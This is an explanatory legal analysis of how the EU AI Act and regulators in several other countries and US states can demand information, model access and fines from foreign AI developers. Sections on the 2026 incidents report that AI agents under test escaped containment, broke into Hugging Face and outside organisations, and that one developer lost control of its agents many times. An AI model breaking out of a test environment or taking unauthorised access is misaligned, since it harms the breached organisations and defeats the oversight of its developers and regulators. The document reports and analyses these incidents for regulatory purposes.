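Most of what the developer discloses goes to the regulator, which the Act requires to protect trade secrets. The public gets a summary of the training data and whatever the developer must publish under the Code.

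### No duty to appear before the European Parliament

The Act creates no duty to testify before the European Parliament. Article 53 requires developers to cooperate with the Commission and the national authorities that apply the Act, but not with the Parliament. Anthropic disappointed members when it sent an engineer instead of its head of public policy to the hearing in July 2026, but it didn't break the Act.

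National parliaments in the EU are in the same position and can't count on reading a model report that the AI Office holds in confidence. The legislators who wrote the Act gave the Commission, but not themselves, a right to detailed answers from foreign developers. They may have thought that specialists would make better use of technical documents, but the public learns much less from a confidential report than from even a poor hearing.

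### Is the EU making rules for the whole world?

Bertuzzi reports that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign the Code. Meta refused to sign and xAI signed only part of it, which counts against that accusation. A broader objection is that the EU regulates what developers do in other countries. Article 55, for example, requires a company to secure a model's physical infrastructure, so a European law affects how a data centre in Virginia protects its servers. Criddle's objection to imposing rules on foreigners abroad is partly persuasive here.

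The usual defense of applying the EU's model rules to foreign developers is that the rules bind only companies that choose to sell into the EU, so a developer that serves only Americans owes the AI Office nothing. Importing countries have long set similar conditions. Foreign slaughterhouses that export meat to the EU, for instance, have to meet its hygiene rules.

I find no legal flaw in this reply for models, but it is less accurate for the Act as a whole. Article 2 also covers providers of AI systems, the finished products that companies build around models, if people in the EU use the output, even when the company has never sold the system there. The reply is also weaker commercially, since few frontier developers could easily give up such a large market.

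EU rules that bind companies only when they sell in the EU can still change what those companies do elsewhere. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this the "Brussels effect" in 2012. Companies often apply the EU's standards worldwide because making one product is cheaper than making two. The effect is strongest when a product is hard to split into regional versions.

Parts of AI development fit this description well. If a company tests a single global model to satisfy the AI Office, users in Nairobi benefit too, and the company can't easily secure the same weights to a European standard in one country and a lower standard in another. Disclosure is easier to split, because the company can send its model report only to Brussels. The company could also delay a release in Europe or offer a different version there.

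The safety chapter's drafters hoped it would become a starting point for global standards. It will be hard to tell whether this has happened, since Anthropic and OpenAI both published safety frameworks in 2023, well before the Code existed.

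## How does the EU enforce the Act against developers abroad?

The EU enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models mostly by asking developers for information. If the answers don't satisfy the European Commission, it can test a model, require changes, take the model off the European market and fine the developer. It has had these powers since 2 August 2026, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. By early December it had sent developers several rounds of questions but had not publicly taken further action.

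Only the Commission enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models, while national regulators enforce much of the rest of the Act (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). Under EU data protection law, by contrast, a foreign company deals mainly with the authority of the country where it has its main European office. OpenAI could therefore bring itself under the Irish authority by making its Dublin company responsible for European users' data, but it cannot choose its regulator under the AI Act.

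The Commission has the same powers over a French developer as over an American one. None of them lets officials enter a company's premises, which in San Francisco would run into the limits on enforcement abroad described in the Lotus judgment. Instead, the company has to send its documents to the Commission and give testers access to its model, or risk a fine.

### Dialogue and requests for documents

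The AI Office prefers to start informally. The European Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues" with developers as "a first tool of choice", and the office held them for a year before it could compel anyone. In Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, a lawyer who represents developers in the EU describes the office's approach in that period as "very cooperative". The Act also provides for a "structured dialogue", which the office may open before it demands information, access to a model or corrective measures. A developer can decline to talk, but should then expect a formal demand.

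Under Article 91, the Commission can request from a developer the documentation that the Act requires it to keep, and any other information needed to judge whether it is complying. The request must give its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and warn of the fines for false answers. The developer's authorised representative or lawyers can reply, but the developer remains responsible for their answers.

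EU competition law has long distinguished a simple request for information from a binding decision. A company can be fined for a misleading reply to a simple request, but not for ignoring it. If the Commission then adopts a binding decision, it can also fine the company for not answering. Article 91 mentions only a "request", without distinguishing two types, but the Commission seems to be following the older practice. It headed its first letters to AI developers "Simple request for information", and if a developer doesn't answer, the Commission can send a new request that exposes it to a fine for not answering, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

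A developer that wants to delay can therefore probably ignore the first letter without immediate consequences, but it would be unwise to give a false answer.

### Testing the model

The Commission can evaluate a model itself under Article 92 if it can't tell from documents whether the developer is complying. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, for example after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts that advises the AI Office. It can appoint outside experts to run the tests.

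The Act mentions access through an API or other technical means, "including source code", but doesn't explain how far this access goes. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) specifies that the European Commission can ask for the model's weights, for access to the infrastructure that hosts it, and for the ability to inspect and modify its state while it runs. Access can extend to every level that the developer gives its own employees. The Commission may also require the developer to switch off logging so that the company can't track what the testers are doing.

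Suppose the hypothetical Delaware developer has reported its Belgian user's death and blamed a rare failure in its safety filters. If the AI Office reads the documents and isn't convinced, it could ask for access to the model with and without those filters and put several thousand medical questions to each version. An engineer in California would have to set up the access, but might never learn which questions the testers asked.

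This is much more than any parliamentary committee has obtained from an AI developer, but it depends on finding people who can do the testing. The regulation tells the Commission to consider whether an expert has had a contract with the developer, or with any other provider, in the previous twelve months. Independence is reasonable to ask for, but Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, points out that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models, and that qualified people often work for the companies that build them. A developer can also send the Commission objections to an expert.

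### Changing or withdrawing a model

Article 93 lets the Commission ask a developer to comply with its obligations, or to reduce a systemic risk that an evaluation has raised serious concern about. It can also ask the developer to restrict the model's availability in the EU, withdraw the model or recall it. If the developer offers commitments to deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and take no further action. Christoph compares this to competition cases that companies settle by promising to change their behaviour, without any finding that they broke the law.

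Under the implementing regulation, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including a ban on making a model available. It needs only a preliminary finding that the developer has infringed the Act, but there must also be an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects.

These measures suit regulating foreign companies because they apply to the European market. A developer that serves its model from Virginia can cut off European customers without changing anything for Americans. An order to recall an open-weight model would achieve little, because people would keep the copies they had already downloaded.

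### The developer's rights

Article 94 gives developers the procedural rights in the EU's general rules on product inspections. The Commission must give reasons for a measure and explain how to appeal. The developer gets at least ten working days to respond before the Commission acts, unless the matter is urgent.

A developer facing a fine gets more protection. The Commission must first send preliminary findings, and the developer has at least 21 days to reply in writing. The reply can't exceed 50 pages in type of at least 12 points, not counting evidence in annexes. The developer can also see the Commission's file, but only lawyers and experts from outside the company can read the unredacted documents, because these may contain other companies' secrets.

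Some foreign companies face a small extra burden because supporting documents that aren't in an official EU language must come with a translation. English is an official language, so this doesn't burden an American developer, but a Chinese one might have to translate years of engineering records.

The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel or reduce a fine on appeal. It can also increase it.

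### Two fines

Article 101 caps fines at €15 million or 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins*, 2026). Turnover means revenue, so a developer that loses money can still receive a large fine.

The maximum fine is 3% of annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €30 billion, the maximum is €900 million. The €15 million figure applies to developers with a turnover below €500 million. For a developer with a turnover of €200 million, it equals 7.5% of annual turnover.

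Both numbers are maximums. The Commission must consider how serious the infringement was and how long it lasted, and it takes account of promises the developer made under the Code of Practice.

Article 101 sets the same maximum fine for breaking the rules on models, ignoring a request under Article 91, refusing access under Article 92 or disregarding a measure under Article 93. Christoph gives a lower maximum for withholding information or access, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million. He appears to have confused Article 101 with Article 99, which sets those amounts for companies that give false information to national authorities.

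The difference matters when a developer's documents would reveal an infringement. If the €30 billion company could be fined at most €300 million for withholding them and €900 million for the infringement, refusing might look cheaper. Under a single cap, it gains nothing by refusing, at least on paper.

The Commission has five years from an infringement to impose a fine. Each request for information restarts the five years, up to a limit of ten years in total, not counting time spent in court. A foreign developer is therefore unlikely to avoid a fine just by delaying.

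### The first requests, August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler. The press reported them two days later, on 26 August, when Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week.

*AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests. Not all of them were asked the same questions. According to Euractiv, a broad group of more than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules. The Commission had contacted developers that hadn't published the required summary of their training data or hadn't answered its informal questions about copyright.

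Some developers of the most advanced models also had to answer questions about safety. The Commission asked how they protect their models and physical infrastructure to prevent people or an AI from stealing a model. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Mätzler likewise reports that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55.

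Virkkunen didn't name the recipients. She said the safety requests hadn't gone to every provider because the Commission was already in close dialogue with some of them. A developer that talks to the AI Office informally may therefore be able to avoid a formal letter, which gives it an incentive to cooperate. But outsiders can't tell whether a company that received no letter had satisfied the Commission or was still talking to it. By contrast, the British MPs who invited four AI companies to Parliament that autumn published their letters.

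The copyright questions show how slowly some companies had complied with the duty to publish a training summary, which anyone can check without an inspection. The requirement had applied to new models for a year, but many developers had published only sparse information or none. I think this is better evidence of how enforcement works than the powers over source code are, because some developers evidently waited until the Commission could fine them, or longer.

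Alongside the requests, the AI Office set up a complaint tool, a channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build on other developers' models. These could matter a great deal when the developer is abroad. The Commons committee learned most about Facebook from documents and former insiders, and the AI Office is similarly far from the engineers in California who know what happened.

### How many people enforce the rules

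Only a small unit of the AI Office oversees models with systemic risk, so the office's published staff figures are easy to misread. When the Commission announced the office in May 2024, it planned for more than 140 staff, and in 2025 it reported having more than 125. Both figures cover the whole office, which also funds research and promotes the use of AI in Europe.

Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which recommended at least 160 people by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone. The entire office had 125 people in 2025, and not all of them supervised those models, so the shortfall is larger than the difference between the two figures.

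The Digital Omnibus also gave the office new responsibilities for AI systems that developers build on their own models, and for AI in very large online platforms. By October 2026 the Commission was facing criticism at home over the pace and resourcing of enforcement, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). It had appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing, but it would need many more specialists to use its evaluation powers on several developers at once.

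### Agents that left the test environment

The Commission soon faced a harder case than missing training summaries. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents it was testing had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026) reported on 1 August that the Commission was already discussing cybersecurity with both companies, before its powers took effect.

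Accounts of what happened next give different dates. On 9 October, *KI-Angriffe* (dpa-AFX, 2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from both companies about the attacks. On 14 October, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) described the matter as an investigation. The companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Reports of further questions followed in November.

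The most likely explanation is that there were at least two rounds of requests. In a speech in Dublin on 14 October, Virkkunen listed the topics as security, external evaluation and monitoring, which closely match the August requests. The questions about particular incidents seem to have come later, at least in their final form. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* (2026), the Scientific Panel contributed to those questions after a special meeting on 9 October.

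In later, much more pointed questions, the Commission asked both companies about every instance in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had changed in their risk assessment and security as a result. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

It makes sense for the Commission to ask about every instance, because otherwise it knows only about the incidents that companies choose to disclose. A company that gives a false or incomplete reply could now be fined, which OpenAI did not risk when it emailed Australia about the Medicare portal.

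The companies' home regulator, the US Federal Trade Commission, also sought information, sending both of them formal demands for documents about safety incidents on 14 October, according to an Axios report that Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) mentions.

### Does the Act cover a model before its release?

The companies may have a good legal defence. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on AI models from the Act until the developer places them on the market, and the agents escaped during tests. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly" does not apply to this activity. He thinks its drafters never foresaw agents escaping during testing, and calls it "a bit of a stretch" to treat such an escape as putting the agent into service.

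An anonymous Commission official gave Euronews a different view, which Bot Mutiny quotes. The official said "we won't enforce in the testing phase" but added that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Hugging Face operates globally, and the break-in also affected customers in the EU.

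The comparison explains why Europeans would want a remedy, but it doesn't show that the AI Act provides one. The international law of jurisdiction could well allow the EU to regulate testing in California that has substantial effects in Europe, but that doesn't mean it has done so. The Act's duties depend mainly on a developer placing a model on the market, and a developer whose agent breaks into a company's servers hasn't supplied that agent to anyone. I think Scannell has the better argument on this point.

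The Commission could argue that the exemption in Article 2(8) doesn't apply, because the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. An agent operating inside another company's systems is certainly in the real world. But the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system "for its intended purpose", outside a laboratory or simulated environment. That sounds like testing a self-driving car on a public road, where the developer deliberately chooses the conditions. OpenAI and Anthropic can reply that they planned a simulated test that went wrong.

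A developer that gave its agents an easy route to the internet would have a weaker reply, because it could hardly claim the environment was sealed. A court might also be unwilling to let a company benefit from its own poor containment. The court would still have to stretch a definition written for planned trials.

Much may depend on which models were involved. The Commission counts all versions from one large training run as a single model, so a company already selling one version in Europe would find it harder to argue that it tested another before release. The Commission needs the companies' answers to settle this.

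The Commission could also argue that a developer that later sells a model in Europe has to account for what happened while building it. Article 55 covers systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. A developer must also document how it tested the model.

Suppose an agent based on the Delaware developer's new model breaks out of a test in April 2027, before the model's planned release. On a strict reading of the exemption, the AI Office can do nothing about it in April. If the company releases the model on 1 September with a risk assessment that ignores the incident, the office can then ask for the April records and treat the assessment as inadequate.

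I find this more convincing than the argument from the escape itself, since it relies on duties that clearly apply to a released model. But the Commission would be punishing a poor assessment in September rather than the break-in. It could also do nothing if the company never released the model, even if the company held it back because it judged the model too dangerous to sell.

Recital 97, much like the Commission's FAQ, makes the treatment of internal use depend on whether the use is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights. It adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties, but excludes models used before release solely for research, development and prototyping.

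These passages support different conclusions. If a company's engineers use an unreleased model every day to run a chatbot service that Europeans pay for, that use is arguably essential to the service, so the Commission could claim that the Act applies. Running a model only in cybersecurity tests looks much more like research, even if the tests go badly. A break-in that exposed Europeans' personal data would affect their rights, but the research exclusion has no condition about rights. Recital 97 therefore helps the Commission much more with models that a company already relies on than with the incidents of summer 2026.

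Developers have at least one duty before release, which is to notify the Commission that a model will cross the computing threshold. So the Act covers some of development, although Scannell's broad statement might suggest otherwise. But making one duty before release explicit could equally imply that the legislators didn't intend others.

### The dates of the incidents

OpenAI and Anthropic could also argue that the incidents happened too early to be fined. They disclosed them before 2 August 2026, when the Commission's power to fine took effect. The duties had applied to new models since August 2025, but EU law generally doesn't allow a penalty for conduct that carried none at the time. Developers of some older models also have until August 2027 to comply.

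The Commission could probably avoid this problem by focusing on what the companies did afterwards. Leaving an inadequate risk assessment unchanged in September or October would be a continuing infringement, and failing to report further incidents might be one too. An incorrect answer to the autumn questions would be a new infringement, whatever the status of the original break-ins.

Euractiv reported earlier in the summer that OpenAI had notified the EU of the Hugging Face hack under the AI Act. The notification doesn't prove that the Act applied, since a cautious company might file one just in case, but it makes it a little awkward for OpenAI to argue that the Act was irrelevant.

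### What is settled, and what came next

The Act's reach into testing is largely unsettled, because no court has ruled on Article 2(8) in a case like this and the views of Commission officials don't bind the Court of Justice. The Commission's power to question the companies is clearer. Both sell models in the EU, which makes them providers under the Act, and the Commission may request whatever it needs to assess their compliance. Even if the incidents are exempt, they may reveal weaknesses in how the companies secure models that Europeans already use.

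On 4 December 2026 Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or slip to January. The Next Web's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying it had "only sent requests for information" and reports that it was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. That claim is narrower than saying the Act applies to any agent that escapes, and probably easier to defend.

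Opening proceedings is the formal step towards a possible fine and does not mean that the Commission has found an infringement. The Commission can use its other powers without opening proceedings. If it finds no grounds for a fine, it must close the case by a decision, though it can reopen the case if that decision relied on incomplete or misleading information.

In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers asked EU leaders to follow the Commission's requests with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary. They also want the EU to check developers' statements independently, including how much computing power they use and how their models perform in evaluations. The independent checks seem more urgent, because most of what the AI Office knows about foreign developers comes from the developers,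 and it will be hard to fine a company for a false answer without another way to find out the truth.

### What happened to X

A case against an American company under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, can take about two years. The Commission opened formal proceedings against X in December 2023, sent preliminary findings in July 2024 and fined the company €120 million on 5 December 2025, the first fine under that law.

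| Step | X, under the Digital Services Act | OpenAI and Anthropic, under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Commission can enforce the rules | August 2023 | August 2026 |
| Formal proceedings | December 2023 | Reported as likely in December 2026 or January 2027 |
| Preliminary findings | July 2024 | None |
| Fine | €120 million, December 2025 | None |

The Commission has moved at about the same speed so far. If it opened proceedings against the AI developers in January 2027 and took as long as it did with X, it would fine them at the end of 2028. By then both companies would probably have replaced the models involved several times.

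The Commission fined X for three infringements. It found that X misled users by selling the blue checkmark that had once identified verified accounts, kept an inadequate public archive of advertisements, and obstructed researchers who wanted access to public data. The last two were failures to disclose information, so the Commission has already punished a foreign technology company for this, although it took almost two years.

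The fine on X was modest compared with the Digital Services Act's maximum of 6% of worldwide turnover, which is twice the maximum for developers under the AI Act. In February 2026, X asked the EU's General Court to annul the fine. The EU's financial rules allow a company that appeals to provide a guarantee instead of paying immediately, so the Commission may have to wait until the courts have finished before it can keep any money. A fine on an AI developer could be delayed in the same way, especially if the company contested the meaning of Article 2(8) of the AI Act.

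In January 2026 the Commission opened another investigation of X under the Digital Services Act, over Grok's sexualised images and possible child sexual abuse material on the platform (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). The Commission couldn't yet enforce the AI Act's rules for models, but it could act because the Digital Services Act already covered X, where Grok was available, and people in Europe could see the images. Nobody disputed whether the product was still in testing.

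The AI Office has fewer staff than the teams enforcing the Digital Services Act, and it faces a harder legal question. Its advantage is that OpenAI and Anthropic have been more cooperative than X, at least in public. If they keep cooperating, binding commitments on containment and incident reporting look more likely than a large fine, and they could take effect much sooner. The Commission would then have to check that engineers in San Francisco were keeping those commitments.

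## What do other countries require of foreign developers?

Outside the EU, few governments can demand much from a foreign AI developer. South Korea's law shares some features with the EU's but has far smaller fines. Japan relies on requests, and the UK relies on voluntary agreements. China requires so much that the leading American developers don't offer their models there. California and New York have gone further than most countries, and their laws could oblige Chinese or French developers to send reports to those states.

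### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It covers AI systems outside the country if they affect users or markets in Korea (Cooley, *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, 2026). The heaviest duties concern "high-performance" AI, which the government's detailed rules define partly by a computing threshold of 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's. Companies above it may have to manage risks throughout a system's life, protect users and report the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. Separate duties apply to "high-impact" uses such as health care, and a single system can fall under both sets (Stimson Center, *South Korea's AI Basic Act*).

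Korea's AI law requires a foreign AI business with no address in the country to appoint a domestic representative if it passes any one of three thresholds. According to the US International Trade Administration, these are total revenue of 1 trillion won ($662 million) in the previous year, AI revenue of 10 billion won ($6.6 million), or an average of a million daily users in Korea. A company may also need a representative if the government has fined it for ignoring an order. If the representative breaks the law, the violation counts as the company's own. In the EU, a representative must resign and tell the regulator when its client breaks the rules.

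IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* criticizes these thresholds for shielding all but the largest technology companies. That seems wrong, at least for AI developers, because a company with $7 million of AI revenue is not among the largest. But many large developers may escape the duty because a company with a Korean address doesn't need a representative, although the ministry can then deal with its local staff. OpenAI opened an office in Seoul in September 2025, the same month that Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives* reported the ministry's plans.

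The criticism of the penalties is fairer. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. For breaches of the high-impact rules, the Ministry of Science and ICT can fine a company only if it ignores a formal order to correct the problem, according to Chambers' *Doing Business In* (2026). The ministry also promised a grace period of at least a year in its *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence*, so fines are unlikely before late January 2027.

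### Japan

Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 creates a duty to cooperate but sets no penalty for failing to do so. According to the official outline on the government's Japanese Law Translation website, business operators "shall cooperate with measures implemented by the government". Officials can collect information, investigate cases in which AI has infringed people's rights, and offer guidance and advice. The outline also sets the aim of making Japan "the friendliest country to develop and utilize AI", so developers have little reason to expect harsh treatment.

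Lawyers differ on whether the Japanese government can name companies that refuse. Oh-Ebashi (2025), a Japanese law firm, said naming had come up as a possibility in policy discussions. The later Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan* treats it as an existing power under Article 16. Either way, the worst a company faces under this law is bad publicity, and the law doesn't require it to have a representative in Japan.

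Japan's government has made requests to foreign companies. In October 2025 it asked OpenAI to stop its video generator, Sora, from infringing the copyright of Japanese anime and manga, and in January 2026 it asked X to deal with Grok's sexualised images of real people. Both companies were already facing complaints from other countries, so it is hard to tell how much the Japanese requests achieved.

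### China

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, apply to anyone who offers such a service to the public in mainland China. A provider whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The provider is responsible for what the model produces, which must uphold "core socialist values". If officials inspect the service, the provider must explain the sources, scale and labelling of its training data. Registration is routine for Chinese companies, and the regulator counted 302 registered services at the end of 2024.

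Under one short article of the Measures, if a service from abroad breaks Chinese law, the regulator can have other agencies take technical measures against it, which in practice means blocking it. China controls the network through which Chinese users would reach the service, so it can enforce its law without fining the foreign company or persuading it to send documents.

The Chinese rules only partly explain the absence of American models. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in mainland China, and in July 2024 OpenAI began blocking software there from using its models. If they wanted to sell there, they would need telecoms licences that are difficult for foreign companies to get. Chinese firms can't easily build a public chatbot on an American model either, since a February 2024 technical standard called for them to use only registered models. The Measures don't apply to companies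 that use a model only internally and offer no service to the public.

A developer that stays out of China therefore owes its regulators nothing under these rules.

### India and Brazil

Neither India nor Brazil regulates frontier models as such, but older laws on computer security and personal data cover some of what developers do.

In India, government guidelines of November 2025 favoured using existing laws over passing a new one. The most relevant duty for a developer comes from 2022 directions issued by CERT-In, the national computer emergency team. Companies must report listed cyber incidents within six hours of noticing them, and the list includes attacks on AI systems and unauthorised access to computers or data. CERT-In's guidance extends this duty to companies that serve Indian users but have no presence in India, and they must name a contact person. Failure to comply can bring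 a fine or up to a year in prison. In March 2024 the IT ministry tried a stricter approach, telling platforms to get permission before offering undertested models to Indians, but it dropped the demand about two weeks later.

Brazil's Senate passed an AI bill in December 2024, but the Chamber of Deputies must also approve it before it can become law. The country's data protection law applies to foreign companies that offer services to people in Brazil. It allows fines of 2% of a company's Brazilian revenue, up to R$50 million per infringement, and requires companies to report serious data breaches within three working days. Since March 2026, a law on children's safety online has also required foreign companies to keep a legal representative in Brazil if children are likely to use their services.

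In July 2024 Brazil's data protection authority used the country's data law to order Meta to stop training AI on Brazilians' posts, with a fine of R$50,000 for each day it did not comply. The authority lifted the order at the end of August, after Meta agreed to tell users about the training and let them object. A developer that trains on Brazilian data but sells little there would have less to lose than Meta, which has a large business in Brazil.

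### The UK and voluntary testing

The UK has no general AI statute. The Labour government promised in 2024 to write binding rules for the companies that make the most powerful models, but in November 2026 the Commons business committee still listed the lack of any power to demand access to a model as a gap in British law. In March 2025 Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, reintroduced his own bill to create an AI authority, but such bills rarely pass without the government's support.

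Britain instead gets access by agreement. Before releasing a model, a developer lets the AI Security Institute send requests to the model, sometimes with its safety filters weakened or removed. The institute tests whether the model can help with tasks such as hacking or making biological weapons, and shares the results with the company. The company decides what to change and when to release the model. By the end of 2025 the institute had tested more than 30 models, far more than the EU's AI Office had the power to test at that time.

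Anthropic signed a memorandum with the UK in February 2025, OpenAI in July and Google DeepMind in December. None of these memoranda is legally binding. Anthropic and OpenAI also made agreements with the US government's testing institute in August 2024, but the US is their home country. Anthropic has also signed with Australia and with Japan's AI Safety Institute, which develops evaluation methods and standards inside a government technology agency, according to Morrison Foerster.

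If a developer withdraws, the institute loses its early access and has no legal way to get it back. It can still test the public version, but only after the release and with the filters in place. A dispute involving Google is a mild example of the consequences. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company in an open letter of breaking its safety commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro in March without publishing details of the safety tests. Four months later, the government signed its new memorandum with Google DeepMind.

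Developers of open-weight models have less control over testing, because a government can download the models and test them without the company's agreement. The American institute did this with several DeepSeek models and published its evaluation in September 2025. A government can do this only after the weights are public, which is too late to prevent a dangerous release.

### California and New York

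American state laws could make foreign developers answer to American officials. SB 53, California's frontier AI law, has been in force since January 2026 and applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has no clause on where the developer is based or where it offers the model. Alston & Bird's *California Focuses on Large AI Models* describes the law as covering models available to users in California. That reading is sensible because California's courts presume that state laws don't govern conduct entirely outside the state.

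All these developers must publish a short report with each new model. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury. A developer with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting its affiliates, must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Every three months, it must normally send the office a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risks from using its models internally.

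SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but only against large developers. A smaller developer that hid an incident would break the law but could not be fined under it.

New York's RAISE Act uses almost the same definitions and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Under the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), the act covers models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York state". Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, and large ones can face penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

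Large developers must also file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, and pay a share of the regulator's costs. A privately held company has to list everyone who owns 5% or more of it. It must name three contacts for officials' questions, but they don't have to live in New York. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares both laws with one in Illinois, which takes effect in 2027.

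Both laws cover open-weight releases, because "deploy" includes making a model available for others to copy. If a bank in Manhattan runs a downloaded Chinese model on its own computers, the model is arguably operating in New York even though the developer sells nothing there.

Whether DeepSeek, Alibaba or Mistral is covered depends mainly on how much computing power it uses to train its models. Epoch AI estimated that DeepSeek trained its V3 model of December 2024 with about 3 × 10^24 operations, roughly a thirtieth of the threshold. Later models may have used much more, but outsiders often can't tell. Alibaba easily passes the revenue test. DeepSeek might pass it only if its affiliates are counted, including High-Flyer, a hedge fund with the same founder. Mistral, the French developer, forecast revenue of more than €1 billion for 2026, which would be enough to pass the revenue test from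 2027, but it would also have to train a model above the computing threshold to be covered.

No filing by a foreign developer had become public by early December 2026. California is unlikely to reveal one, because its public records law exempts incident reports and internal risk summaries, and the state's annual report will be anonymous. New York must publish a list of the large developers that have filed. Its registration portal opened on 10 November, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026), and the deadline is 1 January. The list should soon show whether Alibaba thinks the law applies to it.

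The states would find some of these companies easier to reach than others. Alibaba runs data centres in California and Virginia, and Mistral has an office in Palo Alto. DeepSeek has no comparable business in the United States, and courts generally refuse to collect penalties for another country's government. New York's capacity is also limited so far. Governor Hochul announced the first full-time hire at the office responsible for the RAISE Act in September (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026), and the attorney general created a unit to enforce the law in November (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

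Even a home regulator can struggle to get answers. California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the attack on Hugging Face and other break-ins. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company answered subpoenas with blog posts, public information and heavily limited accounts of a few incidents, and that it admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reported no reply from OpenAI to a request for comment. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

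The complaint's title page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance and doesn't mention SB 53. Its list of victims includes "foreign government databases storing sensitive health information", so the suit partly concerns harm to people outside the United States. It may reveal details of the Medicare breach that OpenAI didn't give Australia's parliament.

### The rules side by side

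| Place | What brings a foreign developer under the rules | Main duty | Local representative | Heaviest penalty | Use by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Its AI affects users or markets in Korea | Manage the risks of high-performance AI and report the results | Yes, above any of three thresholds, if it has no Korean address | 30 million won (about $20,000) | Grace period on fines |
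| Japan | AI business in Japan | Cooperate with the government | No | Bad publicity | Requests to OpenAI and X |
| China | Service to the public in mainland China | Pass a security assessment, register and control content | Not under the Measures | Suspension or blocking | Hundreds of Chinese services registered |
| India | Service to users in India | Report cyber incidents within 6 hours | A named contact | A year in prison or a fine | No known case against a frontier developer |
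| Brazil | Service to people in Brazil, or use of their data | Protect personal data and report serious breaches within 3 working days | Yes, for services children are likely to use | 2% of Brazilian revenue, up to R$50 million per infringement | Order to Meta in 2024 |
| UK | The developer's own agreement | Whatever it has promised | No | None | More than 30 models tested by the end of 2025 |
| California | Training above 10^26 operations | Publish safety information and report incidents within 15 days | No | $1 million per violation | No known penalty under SB 53 |
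| New York | The same, if the model is developed, deployed or operating in the state | Register, publish safety information and report incidents within 72 hours | No, but three named contacts | $3 million per repeat violation | Starts 1 January 2027 |

Rules most often apply to foreign developers when they enter a country's market, as in the EU. California and New York also set a threshold for the computing power used to train a model, which spares small companies but could miss a capable model that took little computing to train.

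Rules on local contacts and incident reports differ more than they seem to. Korea requires a foreign developer's representative to be in the country, while New York accepts a foreign telephone number. India sets the shortest deadline for reporting an incident, Korea's AI Basic Act sets none, and developers report to the British institute only what they have agreed to report.

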